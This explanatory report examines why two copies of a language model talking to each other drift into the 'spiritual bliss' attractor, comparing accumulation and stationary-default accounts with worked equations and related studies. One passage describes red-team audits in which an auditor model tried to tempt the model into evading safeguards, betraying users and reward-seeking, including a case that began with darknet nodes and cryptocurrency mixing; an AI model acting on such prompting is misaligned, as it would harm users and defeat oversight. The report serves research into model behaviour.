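# Compounding of small per-turn biases in language model self-dialogue

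## What happens when two copies of a model talk to each other

A language model is a computer program that reads text and writes what comes next. In a chatbot such as Claude or ChatGPT, the model writes one side of a conversation and a person writes the other. Researchers sometimes replace the person with a second copy of the model, so that each copy receives the other's replies as input. This is called a self-dialogue, and it can run for as many turns as the researchers allow.

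Self-dialogues tend to drift, often in directions that are hard to predict from the first few messages. The best-known case comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which describes the company's tests of the two models before their release that May. When two copies of Opus 4 could talk about anything, they usually moved from greetings to the nature of consciousness, then to effusive thanks, cosmic unity, emoji and near silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and wrote that it had emerged without intentional training. Some other models end up in a similar state, while others have their own odd endings. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a 2026 post, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, tends to draft and redraft systems.

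### How researchers run a self-dialogue

Kyle Fish, who works on the possible welfare of AI models at Anthropic, described the company's version of this experiment on the 80,000 Hours podcast. His team connected two instances of Claude and told them they could do whatever they wanted. An instance is a single running conversation with a model. Both instances have the same learned parameters, so they differ only in the text each receives as input.

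*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) describes a setup in enough detail to reproduce. The same short instruction tells each speaker that it is an AI agent in dialogue with another AI agent, that it may explore any topic, and that there are no constraints on where the dialogue may lead. The first message is "Hello!", and the exchange ends after 60 messages, 30 from each speaker. Four of the seven models tested with this setup reached the bliss state.

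A script passes messages between the two copies. Chat models work from a transcript that labels the person's messages "user" and the model's messages "assistant". Since a self-dialogue has no person in it, the script normally keeps a separate transcript for each copy, labeling that copy's own messages "assistant" and the other copy's messages "user". Each copy therefore responds to the other as it would to a human user.

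The script also has to supply the model's memory of the conversation. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, explains that the company's interface is stateless by default, so the caller sends the full conversation history with every request. To produce the thirtieth reply, the model reads the opening instruction and all 29 earlier messages. The opening therefore stays in the model's input, at least in dialogues of this length, but it soon makes up a tiny share of the text. A human wrote those few dozen words, and the model wrote everything after them. No human takes part after the opening who might get bored, change the subject or ask a practical question.

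Studies count turns differently. In this report, a turn is one reply by one speaker, so the dialogues of Lopez-Sola and colleagues last 60 turns. Anthropic describes its main set as 30-turn dialogues without defining a turn, but elsewhere in the same document it equates 32 turns with 16 for each side, so the 30 turns are probably single replies too.

### The Claude Opus 4 results

Anthropic gave the two instances very open-ended instructions, such as "You have complete freedom" or "Feel free to pursue whatever you want". In 90 to 100% of the dialogues, the instances quickly turned to consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence. The tone was warm, curious and enthusiastic throughout. Some pairs also discussed what it is like for one AI to communicate with another, or made up stories together.

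The dialogues moved from philosophy to gratitude and then to spiritual or poetic writing. By turn 30, most had reached themes of cosmic unity or collective consciousness, commonly with some Sanskrit, messages built from emoji, or "silence" in the form of blank space. The spiritual writing almost never mentioned supernatural beings and drew mostly on ideas associated with Buddhism and other Eastern traditions.

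To put numbers on this, Anthropic counted words and emoji in 200 dialogues of 30 turns each. A selection:

| Word or emoji | Average uses per transcript | Share of transcripts containing it | Most uses in one transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| consciousness | 95.7 | 100% | 553 |
| dance | 60.0 | 99% | 531 |
| eternal | 53.8 | 99.5% | 342 |
| love | 52.8 | 95% | 411 |
| universe | 37.6 | 99% | 267 |
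| 💫 | 29.5 | 65.5% | 511 |
| 🙏 | 13.1 | 42.5% | 136 |
| 🌀 | 15.0 | 16.5% | 2,725 |

"Consciousness" appears about 96 times per transcript, or roughly three times per turn. The uniformity of the vocabulary is even more striking, with "eternal" appearing in all but one of the 200 transcripts. Emoji use varies much more. The most common emoji is absent from a third of the dialogues, and the averages can mislead. Spiral emoji average 15 per transcript, but a single dialogue contributed 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 total. The counts also have no baseline from ordinary conversations, which matters little for "eternal" but makes the high ranks of "every" and "always" hard to interpret.

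A later count gives a lower figure for the same model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third-party summary of tests that Anthropic ran on seven of its models, reports that consciousness was the most common topic in Opus 4's self-dialogues, but with a share of only about 35%. The two results can both be right, because a dialogue can touch on consciousness early on, as nearly all of them did in 2025, and still have something else as its main topic. So the 90 to 100% figure is best read as the share of dialogues that discussed consciousness at any point.

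The bliss state also depends on the instances having to continue the conversation. When Anthropic let them end the dialogue at any time, they did so after about seven turns on average. These short dialogues included the philosophy and the thanks, but typically ended naturally before any spiritual exploration, emoji exchanges or meditative silence. The long dialogues show how Opus 4 behaves when it has to keep replying after the conversation could reasonably have finished.

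The bliss state also appeared outside idle conversation, in Anthropic's automated audits, where the model had specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. In these audits, an AI auditor posed as a human user and tried to draw bad behaviour out of the model. The auditors worked from 207 written instructions, which included tempting the model to evade its safeguards and arguing it into betraying its users. About 13% of the interactions entered the bliss state within 50 turns. In one example, the auditor was trying to elicit dangerous reward-seeking. The model began with darknet nodes and cryptocurrency mixing, moved on to the "profound beauty" of growing beyond the need for control, and finished with the Japanese characters for "one", "nothingness" and "emptiness".

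The 13% figure is striking but needs careful interpretation. The auditor was also built on Claude, usually a version without the harmlessness training, so these conversations were closer to self-dialogues than the word "audit" suggests. One type of instruction asked the two sides to talk freely as AI systems. Most audits stopped at 32 turns and only a subset ran to 100, so a figure for 50 turns presumably relies on the longer runs, though Anthropic does not report the figure by conversation length. Still, the darknet example shows that a conversation can reach this ending even when it starts far from spirituality.

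### From greeting to silence

Anthropic published excerpts from one dialogue as a representative example. The opening is polite and would not look out of place in a chat with a customer. The first speaker writes that it is "interesting to be connected with another AI model" and suggests comparing experiences or reasoning about something together. The second replies that it appreciates the openness and wonders whether the two handle ambiguity differently.

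By the middle of the conversation, the register has changed completely. The first speaker quotes a phrase from its partner's last message, about consciousness celebrating its own creativity, and says that it "brings tears to metaphorical eyes" and that the conversation has gone "from uncertainty to cosmic participation". The second speaker repeats those words almost exactly, then goes further, calling the pair "living proof of consciousness's self-transcendent nature" and comparing their exchange to a hologram in which each fragment contains the whole.

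Near the end, the messages get shorter. In one, a copy opens with folded-hands and sparkles emoji, writes that "all words dissolve" in the perfect silence, and closes with "Namaste". The other replies with "Namaste" and a line of stage direction. The next message is a folded-hands emoji with the word "Silence" in brackets, followed by "Perfect stillness", also in brackets.

The middle excerpt is the most instructive because a single reply both echoes the previous message and slightly intensifies it. But Anthropic chose the excerpts, and they leave out most of the steps in between, so they can illustrate a gradual escalation without proving that it happened. Three excerpts from a conversation that jumped abruptly from one register to the next would look the same.

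### Tilt, accumulation and attractors

The **end state** of a self-dialogue is the theme and style it settles into. For Opus 4, the theme is gratitude and unity, and the style is emoji, very short lines and silence.

A **tilt** is the average shift in some direction from a message to its reply. For example, if replies average 2 points warmer than the messages they answer, on a warmth scale from 0 to 100, the tilt is 2 points. Nobody would notice it in a single reply, because individual replies vary by much more than that.

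**Accumulation** is the build-up of tilts over turns, which happens because each reply starts from the last. If *x*₀ is the score of the opening and *b* is the tilt, the expected score after *n* turns is

*x*ₙ = *x*₀ + *nb*,

so a tilt of 2 adds 60 points over 30 turns. The sum can't go on forever on a scale that stops at 100. An online essay, *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, describes one version of this picture, in which every turn raises some property of the conversation and the bliss state is the point where that property is at its maximum.

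A **restoring pull** is any tendency of a reply to move the conversation back from an extreme. If each reply adds 2 points to the score but also removes a tenth of the score so far, a dialogue that starts at 0 climbs more and more slowly and levels off at 20, where the gain equals the loss. A dialogue that starts at 90 comes down to 20 as well.

In that example, 20 is an **attractor**, a state that a repeated process approaches from many starting points and then stays near. The term comes from the mathematics of systems that change step by step. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, use it for stable sets of behaviours that conversations between models settle into whatever the topic. They write "attractor-like", since a conversation is not a number on a scale. Saying that Opus 4 has a bliss attractor means that many dialogues reach that state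 and stay there, but it doesn't explain what takes them there.

### The puzzle

Single replies from these models look normal. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Scott Alexander notes that the model answers a question about flatworm genetics with no detectable leaning toward the spiritual. But when the same model replies to itself for a few dozen turns, the conversation ends in mantras.

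The endings also resemble one another, which may be harder to explain. In *Claude Finds God*, a July 2025 interview, Fish and Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, recalled their surprise at how little prompting the models needed to reach a state of bliss. Bowman called this the default outcome for Opus 4 unless a prompt steers the conversation elsewhere. Fish had designed his experiments to lead the models as little as possible, and found that basically every dialogue followed the same path, with some variation. He was not too surprised that two models talking to each other went to some extreme, but he would not have guessed that it would so overwhelmingly be this one.

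Alexander's explanation is that every reply leans very slightly toward the spiritual, and these biases add up because each reply becomes part of the next input. A rival explanation is that a conversation with no outside input gradually loses the influence of its opening and returns to the model's **default**, the mix of outputs it settles into when it runs on its own text for long enough, whatever the opening was. A third possibility is that the dialogue passes through stages, each of which sets up the next, until neither copy has anything left to add and the two begin to repeat themselves.

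## The case for accumulation: a slight tilt in every reply adds up

Scott Alexander made the case for accumulation in a June 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten. In his view, a language model imitates characters more than it has traits of its own, so a company that trains a model to show one trait also gets the other traits that usually go with it. Anthropic presumably wanted Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and the stock character who fits that description is "kind of a hippie". Alexander argues that because hippies have a slight bias toward talking about consciousness and spiritual bliss, Claude has one too.

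Alexander supports this with examples of traits that nobody seems to have asked for. If a user insists that Claude name a gender, its answers lean female, although Anthropic gave it a male name. Alexander attributes this to the stereotype of the helpful secretary. Claude also favours animal rights so consistently that when Anthropic's researchers wanted a task it might refuse, they asked it to help a factory farming company. These examples make it plausible that training for kindness and helpfulness also produces traits that nobody requested, but Alexander offers no measurement of a spiritual bias.

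Alexander compares a self-dialogue to an image model that redraws its own pictures until a slight bias dominates them. Claude's hippie-like bias is too small to see in an answer about flatworm genetics, but "absent any grounding" it accumulates over hundreds of interactions until the conversation is as hippie-like as possible, which for Claude means spiritual bliss. Alexander calls this just a theory, though a less weird one than the alternatives.

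A user's questions keep grounding the conversation in something outside it, which stops a bias from building up, but a self-dialogue has no such messages. Alexander can therefore use the same small bias to explain both normal single replies and extreme endings. The account is also testable, because the bias must be present in ordinary replies and should show up in an average over enough of them.

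A reader in the comments on Astral Codex Ten suggested that the copies of Claude don't reinforce each other at all. The training data may contain, explicitly or by implication, a science-fiction story in which two advanced AIs meet and drift into mysticism, and each copy follows that script. The reader proposed asking a single Claude to write both sides of such a conversation. Another reader tried it and got a transcript about consciousness and empathy, with no mysticism, meditation or Buddhism. One transcript is weak evidence, and if it was short, the result is also what we would expect from accumulation, because the tilt would have had few turns to build.

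### Adding and amplifying

In the July 2025 interview with Sam Bowman and Fish, Bowman said that Alexander's frame "feels about right". In his slightly different version, models learn during fine-tuning (the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) to take conversations in a warmer, more curious and more open-hearted direction. When that tendency builds on itself 50 times, he said, the result is mantras and spiral emojis. He didn't explain where the tendency comes from, saying only that models learn it "for whatever reason".

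Alexander proposes a bias toward a subject, spirituality, while Bowman proposes one toward a manner, warmth. A bias toward spirituality would lead directly to the bliss state as it accumulated. A bias toward warmth would leave unexplained why extreme warmth takes the form of Sanskrit and silence. In an anecdote from the Astral Codex Ten comments, a reader had two ChatGPT instances talk about meatballs, and after about ten messages both had become meatball evangelists "to a degree no man could match". This fits Bowman's version better, because the instances grew more enthusiastic without changing the subject.

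On 80,000 Hours, Kyle Fish described the bliss state as a "recursive amplification" of subtle tendencies and said that the models' agreeableness probably plays a part. In his account, Claude tends to affirm whoever it is talking to, normally a human with different views and goals who may well change the subject. A second copy of Claude probably shares the first one's interests and is just as affirming, so each amplifies the other. Ko and Geiping summarize Alexander's account similarly, saying that each model reflects back a slightly intensified version of its partner's positive tendencies. They present this as a potential explanation of a phenomenon that remains poorly understood.

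These descriptions mix two different processes. A reply can add a fixed amount of warmth whatever the last message was like, or it can exaggerate the warmth that is already there. Only the second is compounding in the strict sense, like interest on savings. Alexander's slight bias sounds like the first process, and "a slightly intensified version" sounds like the second.

### Which property builds up?

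The essay *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, posted on the forum LessWrong, gives a more abstract version of the account. It treats the conversation as a hidden Markov model, a system that moves from state to state by chance and that an observer sees only through its outputs. Here the hidden states are the positions of the two speakers, and the outputs are their messages. After each turn, a speaker's new position depends on its old one and on the partner's last message. The essay names four candidates for the property that rises with every turn:

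- **Simplicity.** As the two positions converge, the speakers have less to say. Ideas like "everything is one" are about as simple as ideas get.
- **Self-reference.** The conversation turns more and more to itself, with remarks such as "this conversation is profound" pushing it along.
- **Confidence.** The speakers hedge less and less, until they sound certain about questions that nobody can answer.
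- **Being hard to contradict.** The speakers disagree less and less, and end on statements that leave nothing to disagree with. It's difficult to object to the claim that all distinctions are illusory.

These overlap with positivity, abstraction and philosophical framing, the three tilts that come up most often in informal accounts. Thanks and praise are both positive and hard to contradict. Abstraction resembles simplicity because general statements leave out detail. AI systems that philosophize about the nature of AI are also talking about themselves. Confidence doesn't clearly match any of the three.

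But these properties overlap only loosely, and they imply different paths for the dialogue. In Anthropic's sample dialogue, the middle messages are far more abstract than the polite greetings at the start and no simpler, which is hard to explain if simplicity rises at every turn. Rising positivity doesn't easily explain the end of the dialogue, because effusive gratitude already seems close to the top of any scale of positive feeling, and a blank message doesn't look like more of the same. Simplicity and being hard to contradict both fit the silence well, since an empty message is as simple as possible and nobody can dispute it. Clara Collier, one of Bowman and Fish's interviewers, raised a related worry that a process that feeds on itself should get more and more manic, yet these dialogues calm down.

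Another difficulty with all four candidates is that nothing in them is specific to Claude. If conversations between agreeable speakers tend to get simpler and harder to contradict, any pair of chatbots should end up in something like the bliss state. Some do, but others, such as GPT-5.2, don't. Different models could have different tilts and accumulate them in the same way, so a commenter on the essay went too far in arguing that if a GPT model prefers math problems, conversational dynamics can't be the explanation at all. But the difference between models does mean that the tilt has to come from training, as Alexander and Bowman both assume, and not from conversation in general.

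The essay also offers two explanations that don't involve accumulation, and ranks both below it. One is that the models prefer bliss, and go there when no user is present to help. The other is that bliss is a breakdown, for example because identical copies lose track of which is which. The essay's author told a commenter who favoured the preference explanation that Claude's choices between tasks don't suggest a strong wish for joyous states. If the copies were steering toward what Claude picks most often in those tests, they might be expected to write a guide to building a cheap water filter.

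### A worked example

Whether a small tilt produces an extreme ending depends on how much of each message carries over into the reply. A simple equation shows how. Suppose that one number describes how blissful a message is, from −100 for the bleakest possible message, through 0 for a neutral one, to 100 for pure bliss. Let *x*(*t*) be the score after *t* turns, and let each reply follow the rule

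*x*(*t* + 1) = *a*·*x*(*t*) + *b*.

Here *b* is the tilt, the number of points a reply adds to a neutral message, and *a* is the share of the last score that carries over. If *a* is 1, a reply matches the score of the message it answers and then adds the tilt. If *a* is below 1, the reply keeps only part of that score, which pulls scores back toward neutral. If *a* is above 1, the reply amplifies the score. Scores stop at the ends of the scale.

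These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has fitted them to Claude. The table shows the score after 30 turns with a tilt of 2, for openings that score −30, 0 and 30.

| Carry-over *a* | Opening at −30 | Opening at 0 | Opening at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| 0.98 | 29 | 45 | 62 |
| 1 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| 1.1 | −100 (from turn 22) | 100 (from turn 19) | 100 (from turn 10) |

The tilt is the same in every row. With full carry-over (*a* = 1), it adds up and the effect of the opening doesn't fade, so the 30-point gap between dialogues that start at 0 and 30 is still there after 30 turns. Both end up at 100, at turns 50 and 35, only because the scale stops there. If Claude worked like this, researchers would see a steady climb, and a warmer opening would get a dialogue to the bliss state sooner.

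With *a* = 0.9, every dialogue moves fastest at the start and levels off at *b*/(1 − *a*), which is 20. The difference between any two dialogues halves roughly every seven turns, so after 30 turns the opening hardly matters and the endings are very uniform. But this level is far below the ceiling, so two copies would settle into a slightly warm conversation and stay there, however long they ran.

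With exaggeration (*a* = 1.1), the bias truly compounds and the climb speeds up. From an opening of 0, the first reply adds 2 points, the tenth nearly 5 and the eighteenth about 10. The dialogue reaches the ceiling at about turn 19, or at about turn 10 if it opens at 30. The opening matters more here than in any other case because exaggeration also widens the differences between openings. The tipping point is −20, where the exaggeration exactly cancels the tilt. A dialogue that opens below it, at −30 for example, moves to the opposite extreme.

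If replies exaggerate this strongly, some gloomy openings should end in despair. Anthropic saw nothing like that with Opus 4. Even in audits that included harmful tasks, it reported no other state comparable to bliss. This counts against strong exaggeration but not against a milder kind. With *a* = 1.02, the tipping point falls to −100, the bottom of the scale, so every opening above that climbs. A dialogue that starts at 0 reaches the ceiling in about 35 turns.

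A small tilt takes the dialogue far only if the restoring pull is weak, because the limit is the tilt divided by the strength of the pull. In the row for *a* = 0.98, each reply removes only 2% of the score, so a tilt of 2 gives a limit of 2/0.02, or 100, which is pure bliss. If each reply removed 5%, the limit would be 40 for the same tilt. A weak pull also makes the approach slow. The dialogue that opened at 0 reaches only 45 after 30 turns and 87 after 100.

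Speed is therefore informative. Alexander wrote of hundreds of interactions, but most Opus 4 dialogues reached themes of cosmic unity within 30 turns. If that corresponds to moving from 0 to 100 on the scale, a dialogue with full carry-over needs a tilt of at least 3.3 points per reply. With *a* = 1.1, a tilt of about 0.6 is enough. The scale is invented, so the absolute numbers mean little, but the comparison holds. The smaller the tilt, the more exaggeration is needed to reach the bliss state within 30 turns.

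Chance variation limits how small the tilt can be and still produce uniform endings. Suppose carry-over is full and replies scatter around the tilt of 2 with a standard deviation of 5 points. After 30 turns the tilt has added 60 points, while the standard deviation of the total has grown to only about 27, because random ups and downs partly cancel. Fewer than 2 dialogues in 100 then end below where they started. If replies scatter by 15 points, the standard deviation of the total is about 82, and nearly a quarter of dialogues end below their start. The Opus 4 endings were much more uniform than in this second case. A tilt strong enough to produce them could still go unnoticed in a single reply, but it should be clear in the average of a hundred.

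A conversation isn't really one number, and each copy's reply depends on the whole transcript, not just the last message. Sober early messages might slow the drift. Or, if every message so far has been warmer than the one before, the model might continue the trend, which would look like an *a* above 1.

### Why one tilt would win

Accumulation predicts that self-dialogues will go to some extreme, but not which one. The particular extreme puzzled Fish, since Claude has many small tendencies. Fish told 80,000 Hours that he had expected the copies to write short stories together or do some math, as their choices in other tests suggested, and he recalled a period when Claude seemed especially excited about oceanography. In the joint interview with Bowman, he guessed that such tendencies may also be present and that the one behind the bliss state is "subtly stronger than the rest of them".

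Readers of Astral Codex Ten had the same argument. One asked why Claude, which must have countless slight biases, keeps gravitating to this one. Another replied that one bias has to be the strongest, and that it will dominate after enough rounds even if it is only 1.001 times as strong as the next. The first reader doubted that biases this complex can be ranked in a stable order.

The equation suggests another problem with the reply. If two separate tendencies have full carry-over and tilts of 2 and 2.002, they add 60 and 60.06 points over 30 turns. The stronger one stays a tenth of a percent ahead until both reach the ceiling. This percentage lead grows only if the stronger tendency also has a larger *a*, so that it multiplies faster. Even then, a multiplying advantage of 1.001 per turn takes almost 700 turns to make one tendency twice as strong as the other. To be ten times as strong after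 30 turns, it needs a much less subtle advantage of about 8% per turn.

Fish's guess could still be right if the tendencies compete. A conversation has room for only one or two main subjects, and if each reply takes up whatever is most prominent in the last message, a subject with a small early lead can quickly take over. But this requires an additional assumption about how models choose what to respond to, which doesn't follow from a slight tilt in every reply.

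The direction of the drift may also come from the situation itself. One reader argued that two AI assistants with no task have little to talk about except being AI assistants, which leads easily to consciousness and then to spirituality. Fish mentioned a similar idea, that smart technical people left in a room without instructions will also soon be discussing consciousness. He found the speed of this shift more fascinating than the strange endings, since the copies often begin to examine their own experience within a couple of turns.

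A slow build-up can't explain why consciousness comes up by the third message, because two replies with a tilt of 2 add only 4 points. The copies seem to start on the topic or very close to it. Accumulation might explain how a fairly sober discussion of consciousness then becomes a rapturous one.

### Carry-over in other text loops

The worked example does not show which value of *a* is realistic. Two studies fitted equations of the same form to language models, but neither used free self-dialogues.

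In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) studied how models drift away from a task. In one experiment, models rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules, such as exactly three bullet points and an academic tone, while new instructions pushed them to be chattier. The researchers measured drift by comparing each model's next-word probabilities with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. As they expected, the drift was limited and fluctuated around a stable level for each model.

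Converted to the notation used here, their estimates of *a* are about −0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B and −0.43 for Llama 3.1 8B. Almost none of one turn's drift carried over to the next in the larger model, and in the smaller one a bad turn tended to be followed by a better one. Dongre and colleagues interpret this as a restoring force. However, scores that vary randomly around a fixed level, independently from turn to turn, would also give an *a* near 0, so the evidence for an active pull is weaker than it looks. Drift did not accumulate under either interpretation, but the models had written rules to follow and received a new instruction from outside at every turn. Alexander's account applies only to models without this much grounding.

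A closer match came out a year before Alexander's post. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) warned that biases too small to matter in a single output could grow when models work from each other's text. They tested six models, all old by now, in 50-step chains. At each step, a fresh instance received the previous text and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. They started from 20 human-written texts and tracked each output's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

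The first step often predicted later steps poorly. In one comparison, Mistral-7B's text was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's was much less toxic. This supports the general idea behind accumulation, that a model's behaviour in a loop can differ a lot from anything visible in one reply.

Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial one, to estimate where the chains were heading. The slope of the line shows how much of the initial difference in score between texts remains after all 50 steps. A slope of 1 would mean that the differences never shrink. If the rule from the worked example applied at every step, the slope would be *a* to the 50th power, or about 0.36 for *a* = 0.98 and less than 0.01 for *a* = 0.9. In every combination of model, instruction and property, the fitted line implied that repeated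 chains converge on a fixed point.

This doesn't quite prove a restoring pull, because toxicity and positivity scores have a maximum and a minimum. If every chain climbed steadily until it hit the maximum, all of them would finish with the same score, and the fitted slope would be close to 0 even though no reply ever pulled the score back. Telling the two processes apart requires looking at the scores along the way. The researchers also estimated the fixed points from the first 10 steps alone, compared them with the texts after 50 steps, and judged by eye that the method worked. That fits a process that levels off better than one that keeps climbing at the same rate. However, a straight-line fit gives only one fixed point, which doesn't explain why positivity scores for the two Llama models split into two clusters.

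The choice of instruction made a large difference. Chains told to continue a text lost the influence of their starting point faster than chains told to rephrase it, and they moved toward a more positive fixed point. On this evidence, giving a model more freedom strengthens the pull toward a fixed point and shifts where that point is, rather than weakening the pull and letting a small tilt accumulate. If self-dialogues behave the same way, the bliss state could be a fixed point that was far from ordinary conversation all along.

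## The case for a default: the loop forgets where it started

On the rival account, each pass through the loop weakens the opening's influence until the conversation reflects only the model's own tendencies, so repetition doesn't enlarge a bias without limit. The mathematics behind this idea comes from research on human language. Children learn to speak from people who learned the same way, a process linguists call iterated learning, and some suspected it could explain why the world's languages have so much in common. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain of learners ends up.

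### Why the start drops out

In their model, the first learner hears a few utterances, infers which language lies behind them, and produces new utterances in that language. The second learner hears only these new utterances, and so on down the chain. Each learner begins with a prior, the probability they give to each possible language before hearing anything. They then update it with Bayes' rule:

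*P*(*h* | *d*) ∝ *P*(*d* | *h*) × *P*(*h*)

Here *P*(*h*) is the prior probability of language *h*, *P*(*d* | *h*) is the chance that a speaker of *h* would produce the utterances *d*, and *P*(*h* | *d*) is the learner's new probability for *h*. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Griffiths and Kalish interpret the prior as a measure of how much evidence a learner needs before adopting a language. The prior covers everything that makes a language easy or hard to pick up, including memory limits and experience with other subjects, so it need not be innate.

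Suppose each learner chooses a language by sampling from the new probabilities, so that someone who gives a language a probability of 70% adopts it 70% of the time. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, as the chain gets longer, the chance that a learner speaks a given language then approaches that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner heard and however many utterances each learner passes on.

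The starting point stops mattering because the first learner's data enter the chain only once and their influence gradually fades, while the prior influences every learner. The process settles at the prior because that is the only mix of languages that learning leaves unchanged. If speakers already use each language as often as the prior predicts, their utterances match what the next learner expects on average, so learning from them doesn't shift the mix.

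Forgetting the starting point doesn't require Bayes' rule. It happens in most Markov chains with a limited number of states. A Markov chain is a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. A mix of states that further steps leave unchanged is called a stationary distribution. For learners who sample, this distribution is the prior, but for other processes it may not match anyone's prior.

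In self-dialogue, the stationary distribution precisely defines the model's default. This default is a mix of outcomes, so it could be bliss nine times out of ten and something else the rest of the time.

### A conversation with two states

Suppose a conversation is always in one of two states, ordinary talk or the theme (bliss, for example). At each turn, an ordinary conversation has a 5% chance of moving to the theme, and a conversation in the theme has a 0.5% chance of moving back. These numbers are invented to illustrate the process.

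In the long run, moves into the theme must balance moves out of it. If *s* is the long-run share of conversations in the theme, then 0.05 × (1 − *s*) = 0.005 × *s*, which gives

*s* = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.005) ≈ 0.91.

So about 91% of conversations end up on the theme. Halving both chances doesn't change this figure, because it depends only on their ratio.

The speed depends on their sum. If one large group of conversations opens with ordinary talk and another opens in the theme, the shares of the two groups in the theme differ by 100 percentage points at first. Each turn multiplies this gap by 1 − 0.05 − 0.005, or 0.945. After 30 turns about 18% of it remains, and after 60 turns about 3%. The table shows the chance that a conversation is in the theme.

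| Chance of moving in / out | Opening | Turn 10 | Turn 30 | Turn 60 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 / 0.005 | Ordinary | 39% | 74% | 88% | 91% |
| 0.05 / 0.005 | Theme | 96% | 93% | 91% | 91% |
| 0.025 / 0.0025 | Ordinary | 22% | 52% | 74% | 91% |
| 0.025 / 0.0025 | Theme | 98% | 95% | 93% | 91% |

This is a different explanation of how normal replies lead to extreme endings. Nineteen out of twenty replies to an ordinary message are ordinary, so anyone who tests the model one reply at a time will see little that is odd. But conversations enter the blissful theme more easily than they leave it, so the theme comes to dominate without replies having to grow gradually more blissful.

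*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) applies the same algebra to models that repeatedly revise their own solutions to hard problems. If a model is more likely to correct a wrong solution than to spoil a right one, most solutions will be right after enough rounds, even if both kinds of change are rare.

The chance that a conversation is in the theme also follows the accumulation equation, with *a* = 0.945 and *b* = 0.05, but here the equation describes an average over many conversations. The average climbs smoothly even though each conversation switches abruptly, so a smooth average curve can't show that individual dialogues drift gradually.

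Researchers could estimate the two chances from transcripts. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) fits a two-state chain of this kind to conversations with language models by counting how often a behaviour appears after turns that contain it and after turns that don't. For bliss, the chance of leaving would be the harder one to measure. If it is 0.005 per turn, a conversation stays in the theme for 200 turns on average, so a set of 30-turn dialogues would contain few exits.

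It would therefore be hard to distinguish between a theme that conversations rarely leave and one they never leave, which Griffiths and Kalish call a sink. If there is only one sink, every conversation that can reach it eventually ends there. If there are several, a conversation gets stuck in one of them, and which one depends partly on the opening.

### When learners pick the likeliest answer

Repetition only reveals the prior if each learner samples a language, but it amplifies the prior's bias if each learner picks the most probable one. Griffiths and Kalish compare the two strategies in an example with two languages, where the prior probability of language A is 60%. Half of all utterances fit both languages equally well, and speakers make errors 5% of the time. Learners who sample end up speaking A 60% of the time, compared with about 95% for learners who pick the most probable language.

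The difference comes from the ambiguous utterances. A learner who hears one can rely only on the prior, so a sampler chooses A six times out of ten, while a picker chooses it every time. In this example, any prior for A between 50% and 95% gives pickers the same result, so even a 51% preference would produce near-uniformity. The result does depend on how much of the evidence is ambiguous. If only a tenth of utterances fitted both languages, pickers would speak A about 76% of the time.

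Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, found an even larger effect. Their languages had four meanings, and each meaning belonged to one of four classes, roughly as verbs belong to different conjugations, which gives 256 possible languages. The prior slightly favoured regularity: a language with all four meanings in one class was about 1.7 times as probable as one with every meaning in a different class. The four fully regular languages together had only 2.3% of the prior probability. But when each learner heard three examples and picked the most likely language, those four made up about 84% of the stationary distribution. With ten examples per learner, they made up 58%.

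Dowman and colleagues concluded that the strength of a bias often has no effect on the outcome, which depends instead on the order in which the bias ranks the languages. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, reads their 2007 paper the same way. On this reading, a bias toward regularity has to exist, but its strength does not affect the languages that emerge.

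None of this work is about chatbots, but it combines features of both accounts of self-dialogue. A bias too weak to notice in a single step can dominate the outcome, as Scott Alexander's account requires. The process also has a stationary distribution that doesn't depend on the start, as the default account requires. It can settle well short of the most extreme outcome.

It also gives some support to the Astral Codex Ten reader who argued that the strongest of Claude's biases would win out even if it were only slightly stronger than the others. This can happen if the model picks its top-ranked option whenever the last message leaves the choice open. The ending is then weak evidence of how strongly the model leans toward it, since a very slight preference could make the same theme take over nine dialogues in ten.

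### Do language models sample or pick?

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software usually samples one, meaning it draws at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. Sampling doesn't tell us how a model chooses an estimate, a topic or a tone, because if the model puts nearly all the probability on one answer, random draws will give that answer almost every time.

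Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, assumed that GPT-4 samples and used the convergence theorem to infer its prior from where its chains settled. In one task, the prompt gave a man's current age and GPT-4 predicted his lifespan. A program then drew a random age between 1 and the predicted lifespan and put it into the next prompt. For each task, they ran 100 chains of 12 rounds at a temperature of 1. They estimated that the chains settled after about 2 rounds for lifespans and 11 for the box-office takings of films.

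They also checked whether a prior recovered this way could predict other answers. In a task about causes and effects, the recovered prior matched GPT-4's separate judgments a little better than a flat prior did on three of four measures, and slightly worse on the fourth. This support is modest, but it matters because it comes from outside the loop. Using a model's default to explain where its loops end would be circular if those endings were the only evidence for the default.

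The results of another of their tasks turned out to have a rival explanation. GPT-4 read the results of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in the next hundred. A program then simulated ten flips of a coin whose chance of heads matched the prediction, and reported the results in the next prompt. Most chains ended near all heads or all tails. Zhu and Griffiths interpreted this pattern as GPT-4's prior, noting that chains of human participants end in a similar one.

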